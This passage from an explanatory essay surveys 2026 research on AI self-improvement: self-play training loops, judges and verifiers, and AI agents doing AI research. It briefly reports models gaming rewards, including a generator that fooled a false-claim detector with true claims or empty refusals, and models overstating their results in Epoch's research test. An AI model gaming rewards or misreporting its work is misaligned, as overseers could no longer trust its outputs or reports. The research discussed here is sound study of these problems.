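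| Designing proteins that attach to a target, in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2 with other tools) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence (1 is perfect) | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The two laboratory figures can't be compared directly because they come from separate campaigns with different sets of targets. OpenAI also warns that memorization may have raised some of the computer-based scores, since the test structures were public. Even so, a general-purpose model beat specialists at some structural biology tasks, though it fell far behind at a closely related one.

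Few forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Kai Williams reports that forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the hypothesis, by the end of the year. The proof should change estimates of how good AI is at mathematics, but its implications for superintelligence depend on whether the ability extends to other fields. People disagree about whether it will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams thinks models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a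 wedding.

### Does training in one field help in others?

Ablations offer some evidence that learning to program modestly helps language models with questions that involve no programming. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of ordinary text and computer code. Compared with training on text alone, the best mixture raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2% and for general knowledge by 4.2%. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50% would rise to about 54%.

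*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little at other tasks. Because the models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled comparison, training copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, some by imitating worked solutions and some by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by imitation often got worse at other tasks, while those trained by reinforcement learning kept their other abilities and improved at several of them.

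Which fields benefit from reinforcement learning seems to depend on the text the model was first trained on. Cheng, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are all common in the original training text, even when the reinforcement learning used problems from a different area. They improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on those kinds of problems directly.

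Together, these experiments suggest that practice in one field carries over to others, mostly those the model already knows a good deal about, and that it doesn't produce expertise in a field the model hardly knows. But the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and practice may carry over more in larger models.

The 2026 results can't settle the question because the companies have not published what they trained on. GPT-6.2's skill with proteins might come from its general reasoning, from a large amount of biology in its training data, or from both. Only an ablation could separate these explanations. A company also doesn't need much transfer if it can train a model in every field it cares about. That training makes the model broad, but the model is still far from teaching itself, because people have to supply the problems and a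 way to check the answers for each new field.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers also dispute what a model gains from reinforcement learning in the field where it practises. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. In one mathematics test, the original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

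An invented example shows how this can happen. A model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Training raises its chance on the first to 90% and cuts its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, its average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each, its average falls from 87% to 50%, because the trained model almost always solves the first problem but never solves the second. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of what it tries.

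In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) rewarded one of Alibaba's Qwen models at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. The effect largely disappeared with models from other families. Wu, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that a Qwen model could complete more than half of the test's questions word for word after seeing the first 60% of each, a sign that the test had leaked into its training data. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards reliably helped, so the gain from random rewards reflects the leak more than it reflects reinforcement learning.

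One of the two main replies to Yue and colleagues is that the original models may have guessed some of their right answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even with hundreds of attempts. However, Yue and colleagues had read some of the original models' solutions themselves and found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined, so lucky guesses can't explain their whole result.

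The other reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, ranging from mathematics to logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weak, and hardly at all in some areas of mathematics where it was already strong.

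Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They built artificial problems to control exactly what a model had seen before. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities when the practice problems were just beyond what it could reliably do and its earlier training had included at least a little relevant material. Practising on problems that were too easy only made it more reliable.

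The distinction matters less in long pieces of work, because a model that has only become more reliable can do things that were out of reach in practice. If mistakes are independent and nothing catches them, a model that gets each step of a 100-step argument right 90% of the time will complete the whole argument about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Sampling an untrained model a few hundred times would not produce a 250,000-page proof, which needs either extreme reliability or a checker such as Lean to find the errors.

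### How much data models and people need

In IBM's article on superintelligence, Brent Smolinski objects that language models need far more text than people do to learn to hold a conversation. He adds that people are far more versatile, since the same person can learn to speak a language, play golf and drive. He gives no figures, but others have made estimates.

On word count alone, Smolinski is right by a huge margin. Warstadt, Mueller, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens correspond to very roughly 27 trillion words, at least 270,000 times as many. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 200,000 years to read them all.

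The word counts are not directly comparable, because the model learned far more than conversation from its text. It also learned dozens of languages, law, medicine and programming, and no 13-year-old knows all that. The BabyLM challenge was a fairer test because it limited researchers to training models on at most 100 million words. The best entries scored higher on its tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn much of how a language works from about as many words as a child encounters, though the best entries were trained on the same text many times and the tests did not measure conversation.

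Children also learn from more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model, although much of that visual data is repetitive. Evolution may have given children a head start as well. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little for a library of training text, but it could hold a good learning method and a useful initial layout for the brain. If so, a newborn is not a good comparison for a model that starts from random connections.

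A more revealing test is to give a trained model and an educated adult the same new material. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023), a person learned to translate it from a grammar book, a word list and example sentences. Google's *Gemini 1.5* report (2024) describes a model that received the same material in its input and translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that models got nearly all their benefit from the book's translated examples and almost none from its explanations of grammar. A trained model can thus learn some new things from as little data as a person needs, but it loses them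 when the session ends.

Better methods can also reduce the data needed for the original training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha, Liang and colleagues trained small models on a fixed 200 million tokens with no limit on computation. By combining several models and limiting how closely each could fit the text, they matched a standard method that had about five times as much data. A fivefold saving would still leave a gap of more than 50,000 times between Qwen3 and a child.

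That gap matters less than it sounds where text is plentiful, since a company trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies. It didn't prevent the proofs of 2026 either, because a model can practise mathematics as long as it has problems and a verifier. It matters much more in fields where each piece of evidence is slow or expensive to get. In OpenAI's first protein experiment, a laboratory had to make and test 322 proteins to find 35 that attached to their targets, and the experiment didn't show that any of them would work as a medicine.

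## Can language models teach themselves?

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started with the rules and random moves, and after a few hours of training it was stronger than the best chess program of the day. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, while a search explored where those moves might lead. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had favoured and to predict the winner of each game more accurately. A better network made the next search better, and since the network played both sides, its opponent improved at the same rate.

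*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) credits AlphaZero with showing that self-play alone can lead to superhuman performance without human supervision. Self-play worked because the rules of the game determined the correct result of every finished game, even if AlphaZero had misjudged positions along the way or played far beyond human understanding. A language model that sets itself problems in law or history has no such rules to check its answers against.

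### How a model sets itself problems

Programming comes close to having such rules, because running a program shows what it does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Absolute Zero* to build a loop in which one language model both proposes problems and solves them.

To pose a problem, the model reads a few of its earlier ones and writes a short program and an input that differ from them. For example, the program might double every number in a list and drop any result above 10, with 2, 4 and 7 as the input. The training software runs the program in Python and records the output, 4 and 8. It discards programs that crash, use packages that could damage the system, or give different outputs when run twice.

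The software then hides part of the problem. The model may have to predict the output, or find an input that produces it. In the second case, Python runs the program on the model's answer, so 2 and 4 would also be right. In a third type of problem, the model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program. Python tests the program on inputs the model has not seen.

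The model attempts each problem several times to measure its difficulty. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The model earns 0.75 points for writing a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one that it solves in six. It earns nothing for an impossible problem, so it can't collect rewards by writing nonsense. When it tries to solve a problem, it earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 0.5 for a wrong one and loses 1 for a badly formatted one.

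Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of problem, then adjusts the connections as in other reinforcement learning. The same connections serve both roles, so each update changes both the next problems and the next answers. The loop needed only one example to start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

A Qwen programming model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain came in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on code.

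The mathematics result needs some caution because even random rewards have raised a Qwen model's score, as the previous section described. Zhao and colleagues also tested a model from another family, Meta's Llama, and raised its average only from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on mathematics problems chosen by people raised it to 20.5. The loop works on both families, but the Llama result suggests a more modest effect.

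### Pretraining without human text

The models in that experiment had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did without that writing too. They started with two small neural networks with random connection strengths. The generator writes programs, and the learner predicts the programs' output one byte at a time, as a language model predicts the next token.

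The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a very simple computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Its eight basic instructions move along a tape of numbers, change a number, repeat steps, and read or print. Any process a computer can simulate corresponds to some program for this machine, so its programs include an enormous variety of patterns, but the useful ones are hard to find.

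The team first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by printing random numbers, and these teach nothing. They settled on a reward that measures whether new output builds on what the learner has been able to learn so far:

r = |g · P(θ_half − θ_now)|

θ_now is the list of the learner's present connection strengths, and θ_half is the same list from halfway through the training so far. g records how a small change in each strength would affect the loss on the new output, and P scales the strengths as the training algorithm does. If the learner has mastered a pattern, g is close to zero. If the output is noise, g has little to do with the direction in which the learner has been changing, so the product is small again. The reward is high when the output is still hard to predict and calls for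 changes along that same direction.

Within 512 rounds, the generator wrote programs that print the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...) and sequences based on squares and cubes. The team found none of these in 164 million random programs for the same machine. A learner trained on random programs also improved much more slowly, so most of the benefit came from the search rather than from the range of programs the machine can run.

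The main test used natural data on which neither network had trained, including web text, photographs, speech, music, DNA and computer code. The learner's loss on this data fell predictably as the team spent more computation, C, on self-play:

L(C) = E + A/C^b

As in the earlier scaling law, E is the floor, and the exponent b determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Cowsik and colleagues list exponents for their own models and for others trained directly on each kind of data. The table uses these exponents to show what share of the loss above the floor disappears with ten times the computation.

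| Test data | Self-play without natural data | Direct training on natural data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 25% | 10–20% |
| Small photographs | 28% | 14–21% |
| Audio | 45% | 24–28% |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 26% | 32% |
| Code in the language C | 23% | 32% |
| DNA | 63% | 2–13% |

These percentages describe how fast the loss approaches its floor, not how good the models are, and the floor is higher for self-play. A learner can discover from programs how repetition and nesting work, but no amount of computation will tell it that Paris is in France. Cowsik and colleagues express this by splitting the data term in the scaling law from the previous section:

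L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + K/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information about a particular world, such as its facts and vocabulary, and D_u is the amount of structure that many kinds of data share. Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, so the B term never shrinks. The team therefore doesn't propose the method as a replacement for natural data.

The experiment was also very small. Its models had fewer than 25 million parameters, while DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had about 70 billion. They trained on at most 34 billion bytes, compared with about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. The method could still shorten ordinary training. A model that began with self-play needed 421 million tokens of photographs to finish learning instead of 588 million, and 320 million tokens of recorded sounds instead of 496 million. These figures exclude the self-play itself, and the advantage in loss had narrowed considerably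 by the end.

People also did more than "zero data" suggests. They designed the reward after trying several others and chose training settings partly by the loss on web text and DNA, so those two tests were not completely independent of the design.

### Practice worlds that a model writes for itself

Many useful tasks require a series of actions rather than a single answer. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes practice environments as Python programs. An environment presents a situation, changes in response to each action and eventually gives a score. It might be a word-guessing game with feedback after each guess, or a simulated database in which the model must find and correct a record.

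The model also writes a hint for each environment, which may suggest a strategy but must not reveal the answer. It then plays with and without the hint. In one environment the average score was 0 without the hint and 1 with it, a sign that the task was just out of reach. If the hint makes no difference, the task is either already easy or too hard even with the hint. The reward for designing an environment depends partly on the difference between the two scores and partly on whether the model's success rate is close to half.

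After this training, a model with 30 billion parameters averaged 58.3 on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, up from 50.2. Training on a fixed set of human-built environments raised the average only to 53.0. The largest gains were on the puzzles, which most resembled the practice games, while competition mathematics improved by only about one point. In a separate experiment with simulated tools, the score on the test most like the practice environments rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

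Self-made tasks can also make a model worse. When Liu and colleagues stopped training the model as a designer and removed its memory of earlier environments, its average fell to 40.5, almost ten points below where it had started. They made both changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People had also chosen the six kinds of skill that the games should exercise. With only two of these, the average reached 53.7, so more than half of the improvement depended on the other four.

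This system's scoring is less reliable than AlphaZero's was. Python runs every game as written, but the model writes the scoring rules. The checks on a new game confirm only that its code runs, so the game may still reward wrong answers.

### The quality of the judge

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gives the most systematic comparison of such judges. It ranks formal verifiers such as Lean highest. Running code comes second. Its results are reliable, but a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Learned judges, which are models trained or instructed to score answers, come third. They can't reliably reward improvements they can't recognise. Self-assessment, based on either a model's confidence in an answer or the agreement among several of its own answers, comes last.

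Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the checks are strongest. This is a problem for self-teaching across many fields, because the weaker checks cover the most tasks. For example, a model can assess its own poem or business plan, but the proof checker Lean cannot assess either.

They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It calls for caution partly because one person classified the papers, largely with keyword rules. Improvement is also easier to demonstrate in fields with good tests, and researchers prefer to work there. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that self-play studies cluster in fields with checkable answers, so some of the pattern may reflect where people have looked.

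In a more direct test reported in the survey, researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again.

A good verifier doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, though. Chen and colleagues also describe a programming experiment in which a model's success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though every reward came from reliable tests.

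### How self-teaching goes wrong

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop for mathematics in which nothing outside the loop checks the answers. One copy of a model writes questions, and another answers each one ten times. The most common answer is treated as correct. The software keeps a question if three to seven of the ten answers match that answer, since other questions are probably too easy, too hard or badly worded.

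Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving 12 six times and 14 four times, and the right answer is 14. The software records the most common answer, 12, as correct and trains the model to give it. Next time, perhaps eight of the ten answers will be 12, with the correct answer gradually disappearing. Researchers call this a self-confirming loop. The danger is greatest for mistakes that a model makes confidently, because these are the answers it gives most often.

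The loop still helped at first, presumably because the majority was often right. The average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 42.6 to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. Larger models improved for longer, but none of the three sizes tested kept improving. Wrong labels are one likely cause of the decline, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

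Model collapse is the gradual loss of rare material when models train on text that earlier models wrote. It can happen even when nobody scores the answers. If one text in 100 contains a certain rare word, and a model learns that rate perfectly and writes 100 texts for its successor, the chance that none of them contains the word is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, the successor can't learn the word or pass it on. An unusual style of argument or mentions of an uncommon disease can disappear in the same way.

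Fresh human text can restore what the models have lost, so collapse is not inevitable. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to be completely closed. Nobody knows how little outside information would be enough to prevent degradation.

The problems a model sets itself can also become too similar. In the experiments with practice worlds, Liu and colleagues normally gave the designer passages from human-written web pages and textbooks as inspiration. With these passages, 100 environments contained the equivalent of 68 distinct ones, by their measure of variety. Without them, the figure fell to four, and at one stage the model produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

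Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked models for 1,000 questions. Without examples, the most varied set had the equivalent of 12 distinct kinds of question. The figure rose to 29 when the researchers drew on the full range of 175 sample instructions. Human material seems to add variety here, even when it contains no answers.

### Fields without a verifier

When no program can check an answer, researchers have to build a judge, and training tends to expose the judge's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues wanted a model that could detect false claims about a document. They trained a generator to write such claims and rewarded it when the detector usually missed them. The generator soon began writing true claims instead, and it still received the reward because the detector correctly did not flag them.

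The team then required evidence that a claim was false or unsupported. The claim had to either lack the known correct answer or mention names that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator began producing refusals and empty remarks, so the team added a penalty for those. With these changes, a small model matched or beat some much more advanced ones at detecting false claims. But its detector had started with examples that people had labelled, and the known answers came from an existing set of questions.

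*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tackles open-ended tasks such as writing and giving advice. In its loop, a challenger sets tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. A fixed judge eventually stops helping because the solver's answers become too good for it to tell apart. The team therefore retrained the judge in every round on pairs of answers, having decided in advance which answer in each pair should be better.

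In one kind of pair, they preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's, because only the solver had practised answering. In the other, they preferred an answer that the system had assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task over one it had written in a single attempt. They then had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, check these choices. Its agreement with the first kind fell from 88% to about 66% as the tasks became harder, while its agreement with the second rose from 21% in the first round to roughly 70 to 80% in later ones.

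The method kept working for all ten rounds tested, whereas two earlier methods peaked after two. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on three open-ended tests rose from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 16.4 when the judge was kept fixed. This is the best evidence here that self-teaching can continue without a verifier, but the gains were less general than the average suggests. The score on AlpacaEval, a broad test, rose from 6.2 to 28.6, while the score on the creative-writing part of another test rose only from 0.9 to 2.2. AlpacaEval uses a language model to grade the answers, so the solver may partly have learned to write answers that such judges score highly.

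Superficial features of an answer can easily sway a language model that is judging it. Yu and colleagues tested models on 150 comparisons in which the length, formatting or tone of an answer could mislead a judge. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. With a written list of criteria, both reached 75%. Clear criteria evidently help, but in a new field somebody has to know what they should be.

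### Learning that lasts

The models in all these experiments changed during training, but most deployed models no longer change as people use them. A model that works out how a company's accounts are organised on Monday may have to start again on Tuesday, unless something outside the model has kept a record.

Constant retraining is risky because the same connections serve many abilities, so strengthening some for a new task can damage an old one. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. It often happened to the models in the previous section that learned mathematics by imitating worked solutions, but reinforcement learning mostly avoided it. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old material with the new, as Cowsik and colleagues did by replaying earlier programs to their generator. Another remedy is to penalise changes to connections that matter for earlier tasks, but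 Chen and colleagues report that such penalties failed to prevent the collapse in the programming experiment's success rate.

Test-time training changes a model while it is in use. The system turns the user's question into a small training exercise, adjusts the model's connections and then answers. According to Chen and colleagues, this can correct misconceptions that a model with fixed connections would keep no matter how often it revised its answer. The changes usually last for one session. Some researchers are experimenting with a periodic "sleep" phase, in which a model transfers recent experience into its long-term connections.

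A self-adapting model writes its own training material. In 2025 researchers at MIT tested one called SEAL, which reads a passage, writes notes about it and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers. Without access to the passage, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the researchers made successive updates, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

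External memory avoids this kind of forgetting by leaving the connections unchanged. The system saves notes, past attempts or "skills" (written procedures, often with code) and loads them when they seem relevant. Its weak point is the quality of what it saves. On the SkillsBench test, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while Chen and colleagues report no measurable gain from skills written by language models. Several teams are now training models to write better ones. A saved mistake can also do lasting damage, especially if many systems share a library.

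In late 2026, a deployed system usually uses files as its memory, and its underlying model gains new abilities when the company trains another version. This may be enough for a company's models to improve as a group, as Kokotajlo suggested, but it is still far from a model learning a new profession on the job.

### Which parts people still supply

The table shows who or what supplied each part of the loop. In every row, training changed the network's connections, so what the network learned lasted at least until the next round.

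| Field | Source of the tasks | Judge | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Games against itself | Rules of the game | Rules and learning method |
| Short programs | The model | Python | Text for the original training, three types of problem |
| Mathematics | The model | Majority vote of its own answers | Text for the original training, choice of field |
| Predicting bytes | The generator | The programs' actual output | Machine, reward and training settings |
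| Simulated games and tools | The model, using human documents | Scoring code that the model writes | Text for the original training, documents, kinds of skill |
| Open-ended writing | The model | A judge that the system retrains | Text for the original training, the first version of the judge |

Of the three parts of self-teaching, language models have come closest to taking over setting tasks, although they still need human material to keep the tasks varied. Judging works well in programming and formal mathematics but is much less reliable in writing or advice. Lasting updates work during training but remain experimental in everyday use. No experiment described here combines all three across many fields without human involvement.

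People also decide when to stop. Chu and colleagues ended each run when its scores on standard tests began to fall, and Liu and colleagues compared the best stage of each version in their ablations. A system working alone in a new field would have no such tests to show that it was getting worse. Even a perfect verifier would not show which problems were worth solving. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop can be accurate, varied and stable while getting better at answering a question that no longer matters.

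## Can language models do the research that improves them?

A language model can also improve AI by doing research. It can change how developers train its successor, perhaps by finding a more efficient learning method or better data, without changing its own connections. This is closer to Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines. It also avoids the problem of forgetting, because developers build each discovery into the next model. The model doesn't have to know much law or medicine to do this research, since a better training method can help its successor in every field that the training covers.

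Before the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla could write software, run the training experiments and analyse the results, somebody had to suspect that existing models were the wrong size. As of late 2026, language models are excellent at programming, fairly good at running experiments and much weaker at deciding what to study.

How much AI speeds up research depends on which parts of the work it can do. In a hypothetical ten-week project, programming takes four weeks, waiting for experiments takes four and deciding what to try takes two. If AI did the programming instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

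### Writing the code

Anthropic says that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the share was below 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. But the share of code is a poor measure of the share of research, because every line Claude types counts as Claude's even if an engineer decided exactly what the program should do.

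Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warned that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because programming is only part of the job. Even so, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the increase is padding. Kwa added that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

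Staff estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers and about 4 times from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Such surveys deserve caution. In May 2026 METR reviewed one that Anthropic had used to argue that an earlier model posed little risk of automating research. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

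### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, here 50%. Length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. The measure doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That rate is about tenfold growth in a year, so if the trend held, the time horizon would be around 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks.

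A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, which is a problem if nobody notices the failures. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, which is not true of much research. Kinniment and colleagues found that models had also improved on tasks that are hard to score, but did worse on them than on checkable tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

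Designing a good test is part of AI research, and it is important for self-improvement because a laboratory that can't tell whether its new model is better has no way to choose between two training methods.

### Training a model from start to finish

In the autumn of 2026, ten AI agents each did a whole training project, described in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each agent ran on a different company's leading or near-leading model. They all started with the same raw language model from NVIDIA, which had 30 billion parameters and had learned to predict text but not when to stop answering. Each agent had six days to turn it into a useful assistant, and could use 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the graphics processors that train most AI models) and $300 for its own running costs. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code without human help.

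NVIDIA had already made its own assistant from the same raw model, so the team measured how much of the gap each agent closed:

progress = (agent's model − raw model) / (NVIDIA's assistant − raw model)

Across 12 tests, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the raw model's score and that of NVIDIA's assistant. For example, if the raw model scored 20 and NVIDIA's assistant scored 70, closing 76% of the gap would mean the agent's model scored 58.

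Visitors to a conference and a website also compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated NVIDIA's assistant slightly higher than the agents' model, at 1,182 points to 1,161, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes. After the team adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers, the two were level. However, NVIDIA's assistant had its reasoning mode off, so it was not at full strength.

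All ten agents followed well-known methods. They trained their models on public examples of instructions and answers, and six then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents spent much of their time on memory errors, full disks and queues for the shared processors, as human researchers do. Using more computation didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and used only 19 GPU-hours, but voters preferred its model to two that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

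The agents then received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten moved closer to NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted ratings, and the median gain was 28 points. Test scores hardly changed. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The instructions didn't mention safety, and after the first six days three of the models helped more with harmful requests than the raw model had.

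This is strong evidence that AI can carry out a training project using methods people have already worked out. But the agents trained a much smaller model, and nobody then used that model to train the next one, so this isn't yet a loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

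### Finding something new

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. An automated laboratory that relied on such reports would build useless changes into its next model, then use that model for more research. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent methods on their own.

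In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had studied the questions judged the results and rejected both.

One invention and two questions are too few to estimate how often AI research succeeds, and other evidence suggests that language models have some ability. Huang and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its models already lead about a quarter of its AI research and development. *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that collects such figures, reports that Claude beat people at choosing the next step in a research project, scoring 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than conceiving the project, because somebody has already decided what the research is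 for.

### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

None of these tests shows whether AI speeds up research in a real laboratory. To find out, METR sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

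METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

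METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. This is the least certain of METR's numbers, because nobody can rerun the year without Claude. METR was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not account for the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

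The estimate also depends on how the tests are analysed, and reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the wider comparison misleading instead.

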